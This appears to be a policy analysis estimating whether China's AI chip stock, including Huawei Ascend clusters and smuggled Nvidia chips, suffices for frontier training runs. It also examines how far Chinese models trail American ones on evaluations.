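China could fall further behind the United States in total compute and still have enough for one very large training run. An analyst can test this by estimating how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) training a frontier model takes and how many a given group of chips can do in the time available.

### Estimating what a model needs

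The first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text. The standard estimate for it is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running the model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, as in inference, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. For these models, the formula should count only the parameters in use, called the active parameters. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) applies the formula to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion per token, and Meituan trained it on roughly 35 trillion tokens, which gives 1.0×10^25 FLOP. Counting all 1.6 trillion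 parameters would give 33 times as much and make the training run look like one of the largest in the world.

After pre-training, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards whatever worked. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 35 trillion tokens, then generates 10 trillion more and learns from all of them. Pre-training takes 2.1×10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning adds 0.8×10^25, or 38%. Developers seldom publish how many tokens they generate, so estimates of reinforcement-learning compute are often guesses.

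### The largest runs of 2026

The highest published estimate of training compute for a single model is about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The figure comes from Epoch AI's database of models, which Our World in Data presents. Epoch AI estimates that the previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

The database counts pre-training and later training together, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. It does not adjust for precision, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, even though most AI chips do 8-bit operations twice as fast.

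About half of the notable models on the list have no training-compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the record for a single training run would have risen from Grok 4's level in July 2025 to about 3.3×10^27 FLOP by September 2026, 3.5 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Either growth has slowed or the largest runs are missing from the list.

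Good models may need much less. Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning, as backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, could still have taken more. Outside guesses for Mythos range from about 5×10^26 to 1.3×10^27.

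### Calculating what a cluster delivers

The other half of the test multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into training the model, averaged over the run.

Huawei's site at Horinger, with an estimated 81,000 H100e, is a useful example:

1. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 81,000 H100e do 8.0×10^19.
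2. At 35% utilisation, 2.8×10^19 of those are useful.
3. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, which gives about 2.2×10^26 FLOP.

In three months, Horinger could therefore do more than twice the computation used to train most of the 2026 Claude models. It would do just under a quarter of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra, and would need about 13 months to match the full amount. Cottier and Bye's range for the site's compute, 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, corresponds to 1.0 to 3.8×10^26 FLOP in three months.

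By the same method, one H100e delivers 2.7×10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so dividing another model's training compute by that figure gives the number of H100e needed to train it in that time. The table includes Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot, has not disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham assumes the same amount as for LongCat. The GPT-4 figure comes from leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days.

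| Model | Training compute in FLOP | H100e needed to train it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.0×10^25 | 4,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2×10^25 | 8,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4×10^25 | 9,000 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | up to 1×10^26 | up to 37,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 186,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4×10^26 | 349,000 |

Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more. The method above gives 372,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and 186,000 at 8-bit, which is consistent with that estimate.

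A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need 12% to 14% of the 2.5 to 2.9 million H100e in mainland China, so the total alone does not rule one out. If outside guesses are right, Mythos needed 190,000 to 480,000 H100e. That is under a fifth of the mainland total, which supports Jensen Huang's description of it as a "fairly mundane" amount, but it is far more than anyone has found at a single Chinese site.

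Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of a model's total development compute, because the developer must first test designs and data on smaller models. If GPT-6 Astra's run was a fifth of that total, an equivalent development programme would occupy about 430,000 H100e for a year.

### How much of the time Huawei's chips do useful work

Utilisation of 35% is probably generous for Huawei's chips. Huawei reported about 30% when it trained its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascends, and larger clusters usually do worse. Cunningham also assumes that failures, restarts and delays limit productive training to 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. LongCat's estimated 1.7 million chip-days on chips like the Ascend 910B imply about 18% utilisation overall. At that rate Horinger would deliver 1.1×10^26 FLOP in 90 days and need two years to match GPT-6 Astra.

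The chips may also be slower than their specifications suggest. The 910C's specified performance is 76% of an H100's, but it reached about 60% in DeepSeek's tests, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

Utilisation may be improving. China AI Dispatch's *Closed in Code* reports that one training team reached 65% utilisation on Ascend chips, about double its result eighteen months earlier. If that rate held on a large cluster and the chips made training progress 75% of the time, Horinger would deliver 3.0×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But the excerpted result comes from a single unnamed team, and a small, well-tuned job can reach a rate that a job on tens of thousands of chips cannot.

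A developer can make up for low utilisation by training for longer, up to a point. Epoch AI found that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a two-year run would occupy the chips while competitors adopted better chips and methods, and the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

### Why a developer can't use the whole national total

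The 2.5 to 2.9 million H100e include many kinds of chips, which differ in software, links and number formats. Cunningham notes that developers can't simply combine chips from several makers into one tightly synchronised cluster, and that there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model that way. It is therefore more realistic to test one kind of chip at a time.

The next table uses the chip counts given earlier and assumes that one developer runs every chip of a given kind for 90 days at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

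| Chips | H100e | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 3×10^26 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 210,000 | 6×10^26 |
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | 6×10^26 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 452,000 to 660,000 | 12 to 18×10^26 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 690,000 | 19×10^26 |

Only the last two groups are large enough for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The smuggled chips are of several types and probably have many owners. The 910Cs are more uniform, but at 18% utilisation, all those Huawei had sold by March 2026 would deliver about 9.5×10^26 FLOP, which is barely enough. The run would therefore take only an eighth of China's compute on paper, but it could take nearly all of China's best domestically made chips.

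### Huang's case for using more chips

Huang gave other reasons besides cheap energy for joining four or ten times as many weaker chips. He told Patel that chips made with China's 7-nanometre process are "essentially Hopper", meaning the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and most models of the time had been trained on Hopper chips. He also expected better algorithms to make up for much of the weakness in hardware.

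The comparison with Hopper is fair for the 910C's 16-bit arithmetic but less fair for Huawei's newer 950 series, which does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100.

Huang's multiples are also about right. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, does the work of three to five Ascends in inference and eight to ten in training. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 GB300s could in theory do it in about five days.

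At the prices used earlier, eight to ten 910Cs cost $160,000 to $200,000, four or five times as much as the Nvidia chip they replace. China could afford that for one important run, but it could not replace every Nvidia chip this way. Huawei would have to make eight to ten times as many chips as Nvidia, and it makes about a quarter as many. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" in its record year, but Epoch AI puts its 2025 production at 800,000.

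### ChinaTalk's objections

ChinaTalk replies that many weak chips fall short in numerical precision, memory bandwidth and the links between chips.

The number of chips required depends heavily on numerical precision. ChinaTalk points out that comparing chips at 8 bits misses the extra speed of newer chips at 4 bits. The 910C is already at a disadvantage at 8 bits because it has no built-in support for 8-bit decimal numbers. It can use 8-bit whole numbers, and DeepSeek has converted finished models to that format to run them, but training a model that way is harder.

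Training at 8 bits can double the Nvidia chips' advantage. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent agreed to rent in Japan equal 37,500 H100e, less than half of Horinger's total. If Tencent could link them all and train at 8 bits with 35% utilisation, they would deliver 2.0×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as Horinger at 16 bits. A developer with 910Cs could still do the same run, but would need about twice as many chips as one would estimate from the H100e figures. The 950 series supports 8-bit decimal numbers, so this handicap will shrink as it replaces the 910C.

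Memory bandwidth is a weaker objection because it limits inference much more than pre-training. Slow memory does lengthen reinforcement learning, which according to Cunningham spends most of its time generating possible answers. But Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in memory. Nvidia's GB300 has only about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT.

The links between chips matter most for pre-training. ChinaTalk argues that a cluster of weak chips has to stop to exchange data more often, so each added chip contributes less and eventually nothing. In extreme cases, it says, the updates arrive late or out of step and the model fails to learn properly.

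That last point applies only to some methods of training. In the usual method, every chip waits until all the updates have arrived, so slow links waste time but do not make the model worse. A cluster could still be so slow that the run would be pointless, so the speed of Huawei's links matters.

### Two countries with equal totals

ChinaTalk's two imaginary countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, illustrate all three objections. ChinaTalk gives each of them 2 million H100e, divided as follows.

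| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Best chips, such as Blackwells | 300,000, in a few large sites | 50,000, in several clusters |
| Middle tier | 600,000 H100s and H800s | 450,000 older Nvidia chips and Ascend 910Bs |
| Weaker chips | 650,000 | about 6.5 million |

The chip counts alone do not support ChinaTalk's conclusion that Huaweiopolis could not train the next generation of models. The 450,000 middle-tier chips would equal about 160,000 H100e if they were all 910Bs and 450,000 if they were all H800s. At 35% utilisation, they could do between 4×10^26 and 12×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and the upper figure exceeds GPT-6 Astra's total. Huaweiopolis cannot use them for one training run because they are of different kinds and in different places.

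China's real stock is also less weighted towards weak chips than that of Huaweiopolis. China has about 1.5 million H20s, whereas Huaweiopolis has 6.5 million weak chips, and China has twice as many fairly capable 910Cs as Huaweiopolis has middle-tier chips. The example therefore doesn't show that China couldn't do such a run.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei addresses slow links with the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 Ascend 910C chips so that each can communicate directly with all the others. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. A reader commented on ChinaTalk's article that Huawei was therefore doing more than connecting weak chips over an ordinary network, and that the competition was now between whole systems.

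The specifications support that reader's view. The figures below combine data from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, with link speeds from Epoch AI.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed | 300 PFLOP/s | about 180 PFLOP/s |
| Link speed per chip | 0.4 terabytes per second | 0.9 terabytes per second |
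| Link speed for each PFLOP/s of arithmetic | 0.5 terabytes per second | 0.36 terabytes per second |
| Power, with Nvidia's system as 1 | 4.1 | 1 |

Huawei's system does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's, and has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. Each Huawei chip's link is less than half as fast as an Nvidia chip's, but each Huawei chip does much less arithmetic and so needs less data. Huawei's chips therefore have faster links relative to the arithmetic they do, which makes ChinaTalk's objection weak for work that fits within one system.

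The drawbacks are complexity and power use. A CloudMatrix fills 16 racks and uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 chips but never put it into production, because its many transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei's system also uses 2.5 times as much power for the same arithmetic. At Horinger's rate, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would draw about 730 megawatts, and 90 days of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost roughly $80 million. The chips would cost about $9 billion, so the extra power would add little to the total cost.

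One frontier training run would take about 1,200 CloudMatrixes or 1,900 Nvidia racks. With either type, data travels more slowly between systems than within them. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell racks, the speed per chip falls from 900 gigabytes per second within a rack to 100 between racks, according to Epoch AI. Developers arrange the work so that the chips that exchange the most data are in the same system.

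Huawei plans a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which will join 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips and is due in late 2026. Its advertised link speed of 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network. Data for a distant chip must pass through several shared connections, any of which may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the figures needed to calculate how much this slows the system.

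Chip supply would also be a problem. At 8 bits and 35% utilisation, matching GPT-6 Astra in 90 days would take about 42 SuperPoDs, containing 345,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026.

### What could stop a run

Limited precision, memory and links make training on Huawei's chips slower and more expensive, and faulty software or hardware can stop it. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and one failed machine can hold up thousands of others.

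This obstacle seems to be getting smaller. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman noted that Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs had each used only several thousand Ascends. Meituan has since reported training LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips without having to return to an earlier saved version. China AI Dispatch reports that CANN now supports between 80% and 90% of standard operations, up from under 30% in early 2024. But LongCat took about a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's compute, so it shows that a large cluster of Chinese chips can work for about a month but leaves open whether a much larger one could work for three months.

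The other obstacle is control of the chips. Huang told Patel that China had "plenty of compute to aggregate" if it wanted to. But somebody would have to take hundreds of thousands of similar chips from customers and rival companies, put them in a few places and keep them there for months, which would stop all the other work those chips had been doing. The Chinese state might be able to arrange that, but a private developer probably could not.

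### Training across several sites

A developer might avoid moving the chips by spreading one run over several data centres. The three largest sites that Cottier and Bye identified in China, at Horinger, Ulanqab and Wuhu, may have about 290,000 H100e in total. They could match GPT-6 Astra's training compute in about 108 days at 35% utilisation, or 210 days at 18%.

If the sites exchange their adjustments at the end of every step, a 10-gigabit connection is far too slow, since each exchange for a trillion-parameter model takes 27 minutes. A connection a thousand times as fast cuts this to 1.6 seconds. A single pair of optical fibres can carry data at that speed, so the problem is building and equipping the lines.

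With slower lines, the sites can exchange adjustments less often. If each site trains on its own for 500 steps of 10 seconds (83 minutes) and then spends 27 minutes exchanging data, the chips are idle for about a quarter of the time, or less if they keep working during the exchange. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation. The sites also need to finish at about the same time, which is harder if their chips differ.

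Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread across sites than pre-training, so chips that could never join the main run could still help to produce the model. Many copies of the model can generate answers at different sites, sending back only text and occasionally receiving updated parameters. A developer could use scattered H20s for this, since they have fast memory, and keep the large clusters of 910Cs for pre-training. Experiments, tests and inference can also go to smaller sites, as Cunningham suggests.

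## Judging whether China can stay at the frontier

China may have enough compute for one very large training run, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must train a better model every few months. It must also run experiments and serve its users, and it has only its own chips for all this work, not the country's total.

### What a developer needs in a year

Cunningham estimates that the final training run takes a fifth or less of a development programme's compute, because the programme also includes experiments, reinforcement learning and failed runs. Inference takes about half of OpenAI's compute, so a rough rule is that about a tenth of a developer's yearly compute goes into the final run for its main model.

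One H100e running for a year at 35% utilisation does about 1.1×10^22 FLOP, so OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 would do 1.9×10^28 FLOP in a year. Under the rule, a tenth of that, or 1.9×10^27 FLOP, would go into the main model. This is twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so the rule gives roughly the right size. By the same rule, a developer with 20,000 H100e could put 2.2×10^25 FLOP into its main model, about as much as GPT-4 took.

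The American figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and are for the end of 2025. The Chinese figures are much rougher. They are also for mid or late 2026, and the later date makes the comparison more favourable to China.

| Developer | H100e it could use |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | roughly 2 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
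| Meta's frontier laboratory | about 1 million |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| ByteDance | 0.16 to 0.27 million, plus its chips in Malaysia |
| Alibaba | about 0.15 million |
| DeepSeek | about 0.02 million |
| Moonshot | about 0.02 million |

ByteDance's figure includes its 10,000 H200s and the Blackwells that analysts expect it to be renting in the United States, and the top of the range also includes the Ulanqab campus. It leaves out ByteDance's chips in Malaysia, which could outnumber all of these. Alibaba's figure assumes that it uses every chip T-Head has sold and all 86,000 chips that inspectors found at Megaspeed, counted as one H100e each. Moonshot's figure comes from applying the rule above in reverse to the estimated training compute of its Kimi K3 model.

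Even if ByteDance controlled a quarter of all the compute available to Chinese organisations, it would have only about as much as Anthropic had a year earlier. American developers' compute is also growing faster. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100e in 2023 to 400,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, and Epoch AI expects that to roughly quadruple again in 2026. OpenAI would then have nearly 7 million H100e by the end of the year, about twice as much as all of mainland China. In one deal, Anthropic rented xAI's entire Colossus 1 site, which has about 300,000 H100e, or 15 times DeepSeek's compute.

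China's compute is also becoming more divided. Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that it was split among dozens of developers, and Baidu's chief executive has warned that the country has too many language models. Osawa reports in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have since begun building their own models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

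### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

The figure for DeepSeek comes from a leak. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions, and a transcript spread online. Days later DeepSeek suspended the funding round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The suspension suggests the remarks were largely genuine, but the figures are still second-hand, and the English version in Sinocism, a newsletter on China, is an edited compilation.

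Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. DeepSeek had released V4 in April, so it must have trained the model on considerably fewer, probably under 10,000. That would still have been enough, because if V4 uses about 50 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, the run took about 1×10^25 FLOP, which 4,000 H100 equivalents can do in 90 days.

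Cunningham also reports from the transcript that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek roughly 16,000 chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. The Huawei chips would be about 10,000 H100e, so they may make up half of the 20,000.

Liang also reportedly told investors that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, whereas China's best have tens of billions, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one that big even if it spent all its new funding on compute. The claim about funding is hard to take literally. Training such a model on 35 trillion tokens would take 1.7×10^26 FLOP, or about 62,000 H100e for 90 days. Those chips would cost about $1.6 billion at $25,000 each, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion. Liang may have been counting experiments, far more training data and the cost of serving such a large model. DeepSeek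 may also have been unable to find that many chips at any price.

*DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion by October. If DeepSeek spent half of that on Huawei's Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, it would get 300,000 chips, nearly all that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. These would give DeepSeek another 150,000 H100e, less than a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

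### DeepSeek's experience with Huawei chips

DeepSeek has used Huawei's Ascend chips successfully for inference but has had trouble training on them. Its failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends probably contributed to the sixteen-month gap between the releases of V3 and V4, but DeepSeek was also short of chips of every kind.

When DeepSeek released V4, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support it, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training. Cunningham points out that "training" could mean compute-intensive pre-training or the lighter work afterwards, such as reinforcement learning and generating training data. Huawei did not specify which. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Before 2025, too, over 90% of 130 Chinese language models had been trained on Western hardware, by Blablová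 and Rahman's count.

Inference could easily occupy all of DeepSeek's Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion a day with the small version of V4, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the large one. As more customers use the large version, DeepSeek has fewer chips left to develop its next model.

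### How evaluators measure the lag

The usual measure of how far China is behind is the time since American models first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, calculates it in three steps:

1. Give a set of models the same tasks, under the same limits on how much text they may use.
2. Estimate an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, so that the chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*))). A hard task then counts as stronger evidence of ability than an easy one.
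3. Plot ability against release date and find when American models reached the Chinese model's level.

By this method, CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That difference means GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

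Percentages can make the gap look much smaller. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, according to a Stanford report cited by Fortune (2026). The lead was 39 points, so users would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. The 2.7% has little meaning because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing the rankings.

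ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6% for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3% in October. Converting either figure into months would require knowing how fast scores on the test were rising.

### The record in 2026

| Model | Released | Months behind | Measured by |
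|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 8 | CAISI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June | 6 overall, 4 in hacking tasks | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01, on Epoch AI's index |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01, on Artificial Analysis's index |

The GLM figures compare release dates. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The Kimi K3 figures come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), in which the blogger scaling01 used two established indexes soon after the model's release. The Epoch AI index combines many tests in much the same way as CAISI does. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is strong at. That index is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness but a poor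 measure of general ability.

These lags fit the longer record. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. METR, an American evaluator that measures the length of software tasks models can complete, found that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 matched the frontier of late 2024. The three models in the table are weak evidence that China is catching up, because they come from three developers and two kinds of index, and cover only three months. CAISI's chart shows the gap widening since 2023, while The Decoder notes that Artificial Analysis's index shows it roughly constant.

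There is less evidence for newer models. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports that GLM-5.3 solved 21.4% of the tasks in a test of tax work, compared with 22% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 17.1% for GPT-6 Sol. That is an impressive result, but one test isn't enough to estimate the general lag. In November Alibaba introduced Qwen4-Max and Z.ai introduced GLM-5.4, as Xinhua reports, and Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI also moved the frontier that month by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

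Commentators disagree widely about how far China lags behind the United States. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued after the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Center for a New American Security puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, according to a Chinese summary on the news site Huxiu. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best estimate of the lag in mid-2026 is 4 to 8 months, and the lag may have grown since then.

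### Why the lag is smaller than the compute gap

Kimi K3 is only about five months behind the frontier in ability, but its pre-training took an estimated 2.4×10^25 FLOP, about the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI released 40 months before K3. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 39 times as much compute as K3. Training compute has historically grown fivefold a year, so a gap of that size would correspond to a lag of more than two years.

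Part of this puzzle comes from which models are compared. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, at most four times the estimate for K3. At the same growth rate, a fourfold gap is a lag of about ten months. K3's estimate also depends on Cunningham's assumption about how much text Moonshot trained it on. If Moonshot used twice as much, the compute gap would halve. Several other explanations could account for the rest.

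#### Efficient methods

If efficient methods explain the small lag, Chinese models should match American models trained with far more compute, even on tests their developers have never seen. Epoch AI's index shows some striking matches.

| Model | Released | Training compute in FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 139.3 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 138.7 |
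| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150.0 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 145.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute, though R1 was specially trained to reason step by step. Kimi K2 Thinking came close to Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. However, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, so comparisons with xAI's models exaggerate how exceptional Chinese efficiency is.

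The methods are well known. K3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Moonshot also trained it to work with 4-bit parameters, which take less memory. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them on much larger clusters. Efficiency therefore explains how a developer with 20,000 H100e can make a very good model, but not why developers with a million aren't further ahead. Perhaps extra compute raises scores slowly, or the Americans use much of theirs for inference and failed experiments.

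#### Learning from American models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer can also use the stronger model to grade the answers of the model it is training. Both methods save compute because the stronger model's American developer has already run the experiments and reinforcement learning that made that model's answers good.

If distillation matters a lot, Chinese models should improve soon after American releases, slow down when American companies block access, and be weakest at things American models refuse to do for the public. K3's results partly fit these predictions. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's code. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks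 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weak at hacking because it was trained by distillation. But K3 would be just as weak if its developer had done little to train it for hacking. K3 also beat every American model at web page design in one public ranking, which would be unlikely to result from distillation alone.

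According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories. Scaling01 also found that Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's index had risen faster than American ones since autumn 2025. The faster rise could be a sign of distillation, but followers may also improve faster because the leaders have already shown what works. Distillation probably helps, but nobody outside the companies knows by how many months. Ahmed lists an American crackdown on distillation among the threats to Chinese laboratories. If that happens and their lag grows in 2027, it would be better evidence of how much distillation helps than any available now.

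#### Foreign chips

Chinese developers can also use rented and smuggled chips. Large firms are increasingly buying Nvidia's restricted B300s directly instead of through intermediaries, according to a Chinese report summarised in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

Foreign chips do not seem to be the main reason Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. They make training easier, but counting them reduces the American lead in compute only from 8–15 times to 6–10 times, which is still far too large to fit such a short lag. The companies with the most foreign chips also don't consistently have the best models. ByteDance, probably the largest renter, had China's top model on Arena in March, but the much smaller Moonshot and Z.ai were ahead by the summer.

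#### Benchmarks that flatter

Public tests can overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it on similar questions or reported only its best results. If this is common, Chinese models should do worse on private tests, and they did in CAISI's results.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (public) | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Fixing faults in published software (public) | 74% | 75% | 81% |
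| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (partly private) | 46% | not listed | 79% |

On the tests that DeepSeek chose, V4 appeared to be about two months behind, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on the private rewriting test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6, which got 60%. The mathematics test also understates differences between models, because a model can't score much higher than one that is already close to 100%.

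CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. This explanation is the best supported, but it explains only part of the puzzle, because correcting for it still leaves a lag of months rather than years.

#### Models held back from release

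American companies don't release all their models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and the public couldn't use it even then. If American companies hold back much better models than Chinese companies do, China is further behind than a comparison of public releases would suggest.

The size of the correction depends on the question. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the lag at under two months for public models, or about six months if Mythos is counted from February. Including Mythos doesn't change scaling01's estimate of about five months, because public American models had already passed K3's level. It matters more for estimating how long China will take to reach the best American level. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview around March 2027,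 11 months after it was announced.

Mythos's lead also varies by task. In CAISI's tests it scored 57% on attacking browser code, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, but only 80% to 78% on the private rewriting test. Counting models held back from release therefore lengthens China's lag much more in hacking than in ordinary programming.

### Following and leading

China has enough compute to follow a few months behind the frontier. Cunningham estimates that a programme to develop a model like K3 would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's 950-series chips for much of a year, or about 25,000 to 50,000 H100 equivalents. The 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would be enough for three to six such programmes, but only if the chips went to those programmes rather than to inference.

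Leading would be much harder. A Chinese developer would need 59% to 68% of all the chips now in mainland China to match the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. By the end of 2026, even the whole mainland total would give it only about half the compute OpenAI is likely to have. Chinese developers could still lead in particular skills, as K3 did in web design, but to lead overall they would have to be far more efficient than American companies for years.

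Whether China can keep following depends on how fast American training runs grow. In the central projection for the end of 2028, the mainland has 7.3 million H100e and American compute has grown 3.8-fold in two years. If training runs grow only as fast as American compute, a programme that keeps up as well as K3's did would need 95,000 to 190,000 H100e in 2028, or 1% to 3% of the mainland total, which several Chinese developers could manage. If runs grow fivefold a year, each programme would need about 0.6 to 1.3 million H100e, or 9% to 17% of the total. Probably only one or two developers could then keep up, and the government might have to decide which ones got the chips.

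## Working out what military uses need from data centres

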